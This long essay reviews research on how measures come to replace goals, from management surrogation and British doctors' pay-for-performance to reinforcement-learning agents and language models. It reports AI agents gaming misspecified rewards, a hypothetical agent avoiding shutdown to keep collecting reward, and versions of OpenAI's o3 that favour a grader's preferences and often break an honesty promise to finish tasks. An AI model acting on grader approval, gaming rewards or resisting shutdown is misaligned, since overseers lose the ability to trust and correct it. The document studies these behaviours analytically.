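Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named surrogation, the tendency of managers to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy itself. A company that wants to satisfy customers, for example, may measure its success with a survey score. Their explanation came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who had described how people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Managers can't easily tell whether customers are satisfied, but they can easily see the score, so the score replaces satisfaction in their thinking unless they stop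 to reject the substitution.

In two experiments, Choi and colleagues compared people paid on one measure of a strategy with people paid on several. Those paid on one were more likely to act as though the measure were the strategy itself. One reason may be that multiple measures sometimes conflict. If customer survey scores rise while fewer customers come back, a manager has to ask what the company wanted to achieve.

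People whose pay depends on a score might pursue it knowingly, just for the money. The researchers tested this by changing the pay. Participants still favoured the measure after the incentive was removed, and even when maximizing it meant giving up money, so greed can't explain their behaviour. Confusion is a much more likely explanation than attachment, since the participants had only just encountered the measure and few people become attached to a survey score in one session. Some may also have continued out of inertia, as Allport's rats kept scratching their ears after the irritation had gone.

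The objection applies more strongly to a later experiment. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people online to stand in for managers. They read a short business case and made decisions. Half worked under fixed pay and half under performance pay, and the case described a company culture that stressed either control or flexibility. Performance pay significantly increased surrogation, while culture made no difference. But participants' earnings, up to 9 dollars, depended partly on their decisions, so some may have followed the measure for the money. The culture result is also weak evidence, because each group had only about 20 people and the case used only a few paragraphs to convey the company's culture.

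Surrogation doesn't require a bonus. In *Surrogation*, Paul Black and colleagues found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to produce it, even when they told participants that the measure mattered neither more nor less than others in setting their pay. They also found support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than distinguishing the measure from the goal.

In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (2024), a related team used a brain scanner to look for that effort. Phrases naming measures produced brain activity similar to that for concrete words, and phrases naming strategies produced activity similar to that for abstract words. Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This fits the idea that surrogation is a mistake people can catch by thinking harder,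 since someone who really preferred the score would have no reason to abandon it on reflection. But the link with surrogation is only a correlation, and people who are good at telling a measure from a goal may also tend to take their time.

In *Information, Incentives, and Attention*, Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang report a field experiment in a large retail chain, where they varied whether store managers saw a profit figure and whether their pay depended on it. Each change raised profits significantly on its own, but combining them did not bring the extra benefit that standard economic theory would predict. Manthei and colleagues think both changes worked partly by directing managers' attention. A manager who starts looking at profit because the figure arrives every month has not necessarily mistaken it for anything else, and the same effect could explain some of what Black and colleagues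 observed.

### From gaming to believing

Gaming can also lead to surrogation. Jeremiah Bentley tested this in a 2019 experiment, described in Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*. When pay depended on a single measure, participants distorted their decisions to raise it, and then came to believe more strongly that the measure drove the outcome it stood for. Bentley attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A person who has favoured the measure for money can relieve that discomfort by deciding that the measure was important all along.

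Letting participants explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the surrogation, and the effect was larger among people with a strong preference for consistency. This supports Bentley's account. The account also makes two of the three explanations harder to tell apart, because a director who began by wanting a bonus could come to sincerely believe that parcels are what matter. That belief might remain even if the bonus stopped after a few years.

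In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that participants who helped select a strategy were less prone to surrogation, or treating the measure as if it were the strategy. Deliberating about the strategy without helping to choose it did not have the same effect, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps choosing a strategy helps people remember its purpose in a way that discussing it does not.

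Surrogation also depends on the circumstances of a decision. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes an experiment on product innovation that varied how flexible the measurement system was and how quickly the business environment changed. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed faster and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. Managers in a shifting market may have more chances to notice that last year's measure no longer fits.

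These experiments are good evidence that people confuse measures with goals, at least for short periods and when someone else has given them the strategy. There is less evidence from working companies, and it is harder to interpret. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argued in 2019 that managers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, had let a figure for cross-selling (selling further products to existing customers) replace the strategy of building long-term relationships. The result was a huge fraud, in which employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The managers may well have confused the figure with the strategy, but an employee who invents an account knows that it isn't a relationship. The same scandal can therefore involve both surrogation by managers and gaming by their employees.

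Some executives want their subordinates to surrogate, that is, to treat the measures as the strategy. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 managers and found that senior executives had designed performance dashboards for this purpose. If the measures are good, this may do no harm and may spare executives from explaining the strategy at length. Herbert Simon's subgoals simplify decisions in much the same way.

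Other managers keep sight of the goals behind their measures. *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics*, a 2026 article in FM magazine, draws on two case studies in the medical devices industry, where managers did this while reconciling competing figures for cost, quality and service. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they are consistent with the finding that people surrogate less when they have several measures to satisfy.

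### When English doctors stopped being paid for it

A much larger test began in British general practice in 2004, when the National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid family doctors' practices for meeting quality targets. It began with more than 150 indicators and supplied 20 to 25 per cent of practices' income (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*). Most practices are small and owned by their doctors, so the people who decided how to spend the working day also had a direct financial interest in meeting the targets.

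Payments for many indicators ended in 2014, but electronic records still showed what practices did. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) used these records to follow 2,819 English practices, with more than 20 million patients, from 2010 to 2017. It compared 12 indicators that lost their payments with 6 that kept them. Recorded performance fell on all 12 within a year and barely changed on the other 6, so a general decline in the practices can't explain the result.

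| Indicator that lost its payment | Fall in recorded performance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | 62.3 |
| Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid | 12.1 |
| Cholesterol control in patients with coronary heart disease | 10.7 |

The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected that practices might be recording less without giving worse care, according to Nursing in Practice's *Quality of care ‘reduced’ after QOF incentives were removed, study claims*. This is entirely possible for lifestyle advice. A doctor could keep talking to patients about salt but stop ticking the box afterwards. The record would then show a collapse in advice, even though patients were still getting it.

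Blood tests are different because the results enter the record automatically. Minchin and colleagues concluded that the decline was probably partly a change in record-keeping, but that the fall in testing suggests care changed too. This is convincing for the thyroid tests. The cholesterol figure needs more caution because, under the framework, a patient with no recorded result counted as having missed the target. Ho and colleagues point out this problem for all indicators of this kind.

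For example, a practice with 100 heart patients might test 90 of them and find 75 within the target, for a score of 75 per cent. The next year it tests only 78 and finds the same proportion within the target, which is 65 patients and a score of 65 per cent. The score has fallen by ten points although nobody's cholesterol has changed. Less testing is still bad for patients, since a doctor can't treat high cholesterol that nobody has measured, but the lower score doesn't show that their health got worse.

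Bruce Guthrie, one of the researchers, said in the MedicalResearch.com interview *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?* that it was hard to tell from the data whether documentation or care had changed. Practices had been paid to advise women about long-acting contraceptives, and prescriptions for them rose when the payments began. Recorded advice dropped sharply when the payments ended. Guthrie wanted to know whether prescriptions had also fallen or unwanted pregnancies had risen, and suggested that in future health services should withdraw payments from a random selection of practices.

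Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it, so the two can be roughly compared. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (2023) found that recorded quality fell in Scotland, relative to England, on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and 10 of 16 after three. The largest falls were in work that staff recorded by ticking a box, such as planning mental health care and checking diabetic patients' feet. Recorded control of blood pressure and blood sugar also fell substantially. But flu vaccination and the use of drugs to prevent blood clots in heart patients did not change.

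Ho and colleagues found the same pattern across 31 indicators whose payments had ended. The median indicator was 10.7 percentage points below its previous trend after one year and 12.8 points below after three. Complex tasks like foot checks fell by a median of 46.1 points after three years, while treatments and vaccinations fell by 2.8.

Doctors evidently did not value ticking boxes. If they had, or if they had come to think that a tick was the same as advice, they would have kept ticking them for at least a while after the money stopped. A fall of 62 points in a year is strong evidence that practices recorded the advice largely for the reward. Treatment held up much better. The natural explanation is that doctors still wanted their patients to avoid strokes, but another is that a repeat prescription takes very little effort to continue.

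Ending a payment can also remove the means of doing the work, as well as the motive. If the bonus had been paying for the nurse who checked feet, the practice might have had to let the nurse go, and the number of checks would then fall even if everyone there wanted them to continue. This makes the test harder to interpret than Allport's examples, in which the banker who longs for the sea can easily afford a boat.

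### Care that outlasted the payment

Practices continued to provide some care after the payment tied to it ended. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) used records from 644 practices to examine eight indicators that the scheme had dropped in 2006 or 2011. Performance stayed mostly stable after the indicators were dropped. The share of patients on lithium, a psychiatric drug, with a record of their lithium levels rose from 91.1 per cent in the last year of payment to 92.5 per cent six years later.

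Most of the reward was still there, so this is not a clear case of a pursuit outliving its reward. Practices were no longer paid for measuring a diabetic patient's blood pressure, but they were still paid for keeping it under control, which they could show only by measuring it. The lithium test was similarly tied to a target that still earned money. Kontopantelis and colleagues acknowledge that every kind of care they studied still had some indirect or partial incentive, which probably explains why their results differ so much from those of Minchin and colleagues.

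Flu vaccination for people with asthma is the most interesting of the eight. The health service stopped paying for it in 2006 after new evidence emerged about how well it worked, which removed both the reward and part of the reason for vaccinating. Practices still vaccinated 78 to 79 per cent of these patients over the next six years, although the statistical analysis detected a small drop. We'd expect this if staff had come to value vaccination for its own sake, but also if practices that were still paid to vaccinate patients with other conditions saw no point in turning people with asthma away from the same clinic. Some doctors may also have read the new evidence and disagreed with it.

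Local health officials in Tower Hamlets, in east London, let practices leave the national scheme without losing money and join a local one that promoted more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found that 29 of the 36 practices left, and that their performance on the old scheme's measures fell by a small but statistically significant amount. So these practices kept doing most of the old work without being paid specifically for it. But they were still being paid to look after patients well, and doctors who volunteer for a more holistic scheme may already be unusually committed.

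In some places, performance fell by more than the payments had raised it. When Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, stopped rewarding its Californian clinics for two kinds of screening, rates fell by 3.1 per cent a year for diabetic eye disease and 1.6 per cent a year for cervical cancer. Kontopantelis and colleagues note that these losses exceeded the earlier gains. Where Ho and colleagues could compare introducing a payment with removing one for the same or similar indicators, they found that after three years introduction had raised the median score by 1.4 points and removal had lowered it by 3.9.

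One explanation is that payment weakens people's own wish to do the work well. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility for the British scheme. If they are right, the doctors would have come to care less about the goal, whereas Merton described people coming to care more about the measure. But comparing the change in scores when the payments began with the change when they ended probably exaggerates the loss. Quality was already improving when the payments began, and some scores were close to their ceiling, so the payments had little room to show an effect. When the payments ended, scores had been steady and had plenty of room to fall.

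### Value capture

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes value capture, a change that could go deeper than surrogation. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version takes over the person's reasoning. Someone may buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up organizing the day around the step count. A student may arrive at university curious about history and leave having chosen every course to protect their grade average.

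Nguyen's main objection is that people lose autonomy when they take a ready-made value from an institution, because they give up much of the usual work of adjusting their values as they find out what suits their own lives. Institutions also choose numbers that are easy to compare across thousands of people, and these are a poor guide to what any one person should care about. Nguyen's later book, *The Score* (2026), contrasts these metrics with the scoring systems of games. A player can care intensely about winning for an hour, enjoy the struggle, and then stop caring when the game ends. A student can't set aside an average grade so easily, because employers will ask about it later.

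In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but argues that it isn't clear what. Every proxy leaves out part of what people care about, so showing that a metric distorts their values doesn't settle whether they should use it. Proxies also have advantages, mainly that people can act on them when their real values are too complicated to measure. Neth therefore uses a formal model to work out when pursuing a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

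This reply seems right. A man recovering from a heart attack may fail to keep a resolution to be healthier but do very well with a target of 8,000 steps. He has a good reason to adopt this crude version of his own goal, and he can drop it if his knee gives out. But the reply doesn't fully answer Nguyen, who worries about people who no longer ask whether the target suits them. A metric could improve someone's life overall and still determine choices that they would rather have made themselves.

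Value capture also doesn't fit neatly into any one of the three explanations. Someone who walks on a sore ankle to reach a daily step count may believe that every step is good for the ankle, or may want to impress friends who can see the total. Only a person who knows the steps are harmful, and would take them even if nobody saw the total, has come to value the number for its own sake. Nguyen's argument about autonomy can apply to all of these people, so Nguyen doesn't need to distinguish between them, but the examples don't show how often people's terminal values change.

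The other evidence doesn't fill that gap. The experiments show confusion in people who had only just been introduced to the measure, and the medical records show what doctors did but not what they wanted. A change in terminal values remains possible, particularly over a long career, but no study here isolates one. Neth gives the example of an academic department that counts publications until its members flood the journals with variations of the same paper. Most of them presumably want promotion. Much better evidence of a changed value would be a professor a year from retirement, with no promotion left to win, who still splits one good paper into three and admits that this makes the work worse.

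## How does a means become an end in a trained AI agent?

Developers can look up what they rewarded an agent for, so they can distinguish two ways it might end up pursuing a means, even when the behaviour looks the same. With a professor, it is hard to say when, or whether, publishing stopped being a means, because nobody keeps a record of everything that rewarded the professor over thirty years.

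Suppose the delivery robot keeps returning to its charger even when its battery is full. Its developers may have added a small reward for charging to speed up training, in which case they made the means an end when they wrote the reward. Or they may have rewarded only deliveries, and the robot may have learned to pursue charging because it so often came before a delivery. Only the second case could be terminalization, because there charging was useful only as a way to earn the reward for deliveries.

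### When the reward pays for the means

Developers can accidentally put a means into the reward when they infer what people want from their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she likes the taste, it will cook more vegetables, when Alice would have been happier with a healthier ice cream.

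In their terms, a proxy reward function conflates reward and value when it is a mixture of the two:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. Value here means expected future reward relative to the agent's long-run average. Adding a constant to the proxy or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour scores best.

A common training method easily produces this mixture. Developers who can't write down a reward function show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which clip is better. They then fit a reward function to the answers, assuming that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people also think about what will happen next. They will prefer a clip that ends with the agent holding a key beside a locked door to one that ends in an empty corridor, even if the agent has earned nothing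 in either. Under the developers' assumption, only a reward within the clip can account for this preference, so the fitted function treats holding the key as rewarding in itself.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method can recover the value function and treat it as the reward (β = 1). This happens when people judge clips by the rewards in them plus the value of the final state, and compare single steps from the same starting point. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

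The amount of harm a mixture causes depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states in a row. The reward is 0 in the first state, −1 in the middle one, and large in the third, here 20. The third state then sends the agent back to the first. An agent trying to leave the first state succeeds only occasionally, say with a chance of 0.01 per step, but from the middle state it can move on immediately or stay for any number of steps.

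An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the first state and one in each of the others. Its total reward over those 102 steps is 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. Suppose the proxy reward matches the true reward in the first and third states but is 1 in the middle one.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
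| Going round the full cycle | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Staying in the middle state | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy will stay in the middle state forever, which is the worst it could do by the true reward. A fairly small error in the proxy causes this. The middle state is one step away from the reward of 20, so its value is about 18.6 higher than the first state's. A proxy made of 90 per cent reward and 10 per cent value would therefore be about 1 in that state, and even 7 per cent value would be enough to keep the agent there.

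The same error would be harmless if the agent could return to the goal more quickly. If it had a one in fifteen chance of leaving the first state at each step, a full cycle would take 17 steps on average and earn about 1.24 per step on the proxy. This is more than the 1 per step it would earn by staying in the middle state, so an agent maximizing the faulty proxy would behave as its developers hoped. The danger arises when the goal has a high reward but the agent can rarely reach it, and the agent can stay in an intermediate state indefinitely.

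Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this example, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for most real systems. But they point to a similar outcome in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari video games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key that it needs to complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can't collect that reward twice. The learned reward function also rewarded being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, another agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

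Developers who write rewards by hand have made the same mistake. In one boat-racing game they rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same targets without finishing a lap. An agent learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its destination, and learned to circle around it. (Some ways of adding rewards for progress provably avoid this.)

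Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which people want an agent to shut itself down. If the learned reward gives credit for steps towards shutting down, the agent may get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. This differs from the usual argument that AI systems might resist shutdown, in which staying on is a means to whatever other goal the system has.

We can explain what these agents did without assuming that any of them acquired an end of its own. The agent on the ladder was doing what earned reward, much as Blau's interviewers kept their interviews short when the agency counted how many they held. If the developers corrected the reward function and resumed training, we would expect the agent to learn to climb down.

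### Collecting keys that open nothing

The best-known evidence that agents can pursue a means that earned them no reward comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up.

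Langosco and colleagues then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. In another experiment, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

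In the training mazes, an agent that pursued keys for their own sake and also opened chests would have earned about as much reward as one that collected keys only to open chests, so training did little to favour either. The outcome must then depend on something else, such as which pattern is easier for the agent to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this with more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features had a strong influence. An agent may more easily learn to pursue keys that stand out on the screen than to follow a rule about how many keys the remaining chests require.

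Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave a more general account in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where they called the process intrinsification. People often start out wanting money for what it can buy, and some come to want it for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that this happens through association, as the brain begins to find things rewarding when they regularly accompany reward. An AI agent might likewise come to pursue, for their own sake, conditions that happened to accompany its reward in training, and its developers might not be able to predict which ones.

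The account is plausible, but the analogy with the brain is incomplete. In most reinforcement learning, the reward function is outside the agent and does not change because of what the agent associates with reward. Picking up a key never gave the agent a reward, however often keys led to chests. Training can change the agent's policy and any value estimates the training method uses. Many methods reinforce an action as soon as it leads to a state with a higher estimated value, so an agent can learn to head for keys without waiting for the chest. To call this intrinsification, we need to know whether the agent has acquired a new goal or only a strong response to keys.

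### What would show that the goal is terminal?

The surplus keys have two simpler explanations. The agent may have a habit of moving towards any key in sight, which training reinforced and nothing has yet corrected. Or it may in effect be treating the extra keys as useful, because nearly every key in training was. In that case keys are still a means and the agent is making a mistake about the maze, like Burke's chickens running towards the bell.

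The mazes in the Langosco experiment differed, so the agent was not repeating a fixed sequence of movements. But it could still have been acting out of habit, because "go towards the nearest key" is a simple response that would work in any maze. Blocking the direct path to a key, like blocking the robot's usual route to its charger, would help to rule out habit.

To rule out that the agent simply mistakes useless keys for useful ones, the researcher would need independent evidence that it can tell them apart. Suppose red keys stop opening chests, and the agent soon stops trying them on the locks but still gathers every red key it sees. It would then be hard to argue that it collects them to open chests. The evidence would be stronger if it passed up a chest to reach a red key.

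The keys-and-chests experiment made half the keys useless, as a devaluation test requires, and the agent kept collecting them even though this took some time. But the result does not show that the agent could tell when it had enough keys. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a correct reward can produce the wrong behaviour in new surroundings, but weak evidence that keys had become a terminal goal.

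### Learning to trust a hint

Language models can also pick up a means that is not itself rewarded. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, such as a note that another person had suggested option D. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. The share of correct hints ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across training runs.

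The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, to see whether the answer followed the hint. When hints had been right 75 or 90 per cent of the time in training, two of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint. At 50 per cent, one of the three did. At 10 or 25 per cent, the hints had almost no effect by the end, which makes sense because a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a random guess among four options.

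Soubki and colleagues explain such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between having the trait and being reinforced. The equation applies to any trait of a model's answers, including one the reward does not measure.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a hint that is right three times in four. It gets 30 right of the 40 where it follows the hint, and 10 right of the 60 where it ignores it. A training step then makes each correct answer 30 per cent more likely and each wrong answer 20 per cent less likely. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 40 to 47 per cent (30 × 1.3 + 10 × 0.8), although the reward depended only on being correct.

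The equation accounts for the change after each step but does not predict where training will end. In the experiment, runs with equally reliable hints ended very differently. A model that happens to improve at arithmetic early has less to gain from the hint, while one that relies on the hint may have less to gain from learning arithmetic. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows a related effect in a simplified simulation, where two ways of doing a task earn the same reward and the one the model uses more at the start can become more dominant.

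Following a hint is a means to a correct answer, and these models continued to follow hints that were wrong. This doesn't yet show that following hints has become an end in itself, because a model that has learned to rely on hints may be unable to detect a wrong one. Similarly, a new employee who copies a colleague's figures doesn't necessarily value agreement for its own sake. Better evidence would be a model that could solve the problem without a hint, and worked out the right answer in its reasoning when given a wrong hint, but still chose the wrong option because the hint suggested it.

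### Working for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test concerning a more general means, finding out what the grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during training. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions.

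Højmark and colleagues separated the influence of a grader's preferences from that of users' preferences by changing what models believed about both. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain style of code and users who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and any difference in the style of their code showed whose preferences had more influence.

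This design is meant to avoid two problems. If the documents had described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might have inferred that users shared it. If the task itself had stated the grader's preference, the model might have recognized a test and chosen whatever answer looked best. The researchers also tried the method on three models they had trained to please, one each, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

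They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. These versions came from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose as training went on, though more clearly in some sets than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

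In one task, the conflict was more serious because the model could complete its work only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to be honest. The documents in this task put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
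| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version already broke the promise in almost 87 per cent of attempts before it saw any documents, so the notable change is the fall to 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It became honest to satisfy the grader, even though the documents said that its developers wanted the task done instead.

This is much better evidence against habit than the surplus keys. The preferences in the documents were invented, so the model could not have been repeating a response that earlier training had reinforced. It had to connect a new belief about the grader to a task where nobody mentioned it. Some versions of the model also reasoned openly about graders before acting, although the researchers chose the published transcripts for their clarity.

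It is less certain that the original reward was right. Graders for programming tasks are often imperfect, and a model can sometimes pass their tests without solving the problem. If that happened during o3's training, the model was directly rewarded for some attempts to satisfy the grader instead of doing what the developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a stronger effect in a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The altered model had been rewarded for cheating, but not for using the quotation marks the grader preferred, so it had extended what it learned well beyond what the reward covered.

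The result may also not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The study was a training-course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter. Still, it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models more reward-seeking.

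### Why varied training might favour it

Valuing keys helps an agent only in mazes with keys, but working out what the grader rewards can help in any task with a grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for comparing how strongly training favours different strategies. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

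Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a model trains for 100 rounds, and each round makes any strategy that succeeds in it 10 per cent stronger. A habit such as collecting keys starts with a strength of 1 but works in only one kind of task, while seeking the grader's approval starts at 0.001 but works in all of them.

| Kinds of task, sharing 100 rounds equally | Final strength of each special habit | Final strength of seeking approval |
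|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,781 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 117 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 13.8 |

With one kind of task, the special habit keeps its thousandfold lead, but with ten kinds, each habit gets only ten rounds, and seeking approval ends up about five times as strong as any of them. *Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier and more careful toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start.

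These models assume that what an agent learns about graders in one task carries over fully to the next, which may not happen in real training. They also do not establish which general strategy training will favor. Doing what the developers intend also works across many tasks, as do several other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that would do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The o3 results fit the prediction about variety but do not test it, because they compare earlier and later points in one training run. A direct test would train copies of the same model for the same length of time, some on a narrower set of tasks and others on a broader one.

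If the prediction is right, making training more varied could remove one false goal and encourage another. Training in mazes with spare keys would teach an agent to stop hoarding keys, because hoarding would waste time. It would not penalize an agent that had learned to pursue whatever the grader rewards, since that agent would stop hoarding too.

### Approval as a means to something else

A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to protect another goal, for example because it expects developers to retrain models that score badly. Højmark and colleagues call these terminal and instrumental reward-seeking, and their measure does not distinguish between them. In one transcript, a version of o3 ranked graders above users in its priorities, but a model's account of its own priorities may not match what drives its behaviour.

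The method could be adapted into a devaluation test. Researchers could train a model on documents saying that, for certain tasks, developers delete the grader's scores unread and never use them to train, select or withdraw a model. They would then have to check that the model believed this and applied it to its work. A model that had sought approval to avoid retraining should stop deferring to the grader on those tasks. If it kept deferring, and learned the tastes of a new grader whose scores also went unread, approval would be a much stronger candidate for a terminal goal.

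## Which mechanisms do organizations and trained agents share?

A clerk might keep pleasing a supervisor whose reports nobody reads, much as a model might keep pleasing a grader whose scores nobody reads. The two would behave alike, but different mechanisms could have produced the behavior. Which mechanisms they share also depends on which part of an organization we compare with the agent.

In Merton's account, the employee corresponds to the trained agent and management to the trainer. Supervisors reward some conduct and punish other conduct, which gradually changes the employee. In Michels's account, the whole organization is the agent, and its trainer is whatever keeps it going, such as members, donors, a legislature or a market. The food bank fits both accounts, because its director trains volunteers to check papers and its donors train the organization to count parcels.

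A finding about employees may not be true of their organization, and vice versa. For example, trustees can abolish the rule about proof of address even if every volunteer reveres it. The Townsend organization outlived its cause, although many of its members may only have wanted company. An organization can also change by replacing people, as the SPD did when its radicals left, whereas a clerk who stays in the same job can change only by learning something new. Applying evidence about clerks to political parties, or evidence about either to software, therefore requires an argument that the same process is at work.

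### One theory for rats, clerks and software

In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and offered a reward for every dead rat. The carcasses piled up, so the officials switched to paying one cent per tail. People soon noticed tailless rats in the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed. Some residents also started to farm rats. When the payments ended, the farmers released their stock and the rat population surged.

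*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) describes such cases as a regulator pursuing a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, the goal was fewer rats, the agents were the residents and the proxy was the number of rat tails.

Their theory of "proxy failure" consists of three propositions:

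- A regulator with a goal will typically use a proxy, because it can't observe the goal directly, can't foresee every consequence of what agents do, and needs some way to rank its options.
- Feedback based on the proxy creates a pressure that pushes the proxy and the goal apart.
- The proxy and the goal do come apart if nothing in the system counteracts that pressure.

The pressure arises when the feedback matters to the agents and they can raise the proxy in ways that do little for the goal, such as breeding rats. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to offer more of these ways, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously. The last proposition is nearly true by definition, so the theory is most useful for identifying what limits the pressure. For example, a company may go bankrupt if its internal targets stray too far from profit, while a government office can keep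 operating.

Goal displacement can happen without any agent intending it. Newborn marsupials must crawl to one of their mother's teats to survive, and one researcher watched 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that the race serves as the mother's test of quality, and that newborns have evolved exceptionally strong forearms to win it, at the expense of the rest of their bodies. Selection has favoured whatever traits win the race, much as training can favour whatever behaviour raises a reward.

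John and colleagues list Merton's goal displacement as an instance of proxy failure, with senior bureaucrats as the regulator and junior ones as the agents. They also treat companies as agents of a market, with profit as the proxy for prosperity, so the theory covers both employees and whole organizations. In their theory, a regulator in one system can also be an agent in another, like a food bank director who supervises volunteers and answers to donors.

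Merton's case fits less well than the list suggests, because a proxy can fail without the change in officials' feelings that Merton described. In a later reply to critics, John and colleagues use "goal displacement" in a stronger sense, to mean that a proxy has replaced the original goal. They argue that citation counts have not completely replaced the goal of academic research, since so many people still object to them. The objections show that some researchers still care about good research, but a university could hire entirely by citation counts even if everyone on the hiring committee objected.

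The theory also leaves out the best-known candidate for terminalization, the agent that collected keys in mazes. In the theory, a proxy is something the regulator uses to give feedback, and nobody rewarded that agent for collecting keys. The theory does fit the racing boat that circled to hit the same targets, because its developers had rewarded hitting targets. John and colleagues also apply their terms inside the brain, where they treat dopamine signals as a proxy for value. A similar account might treat an agent's value estimates as an internal proxy, but someone would first have to work out what acts as the regulator.

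### Objections to a single mechanism

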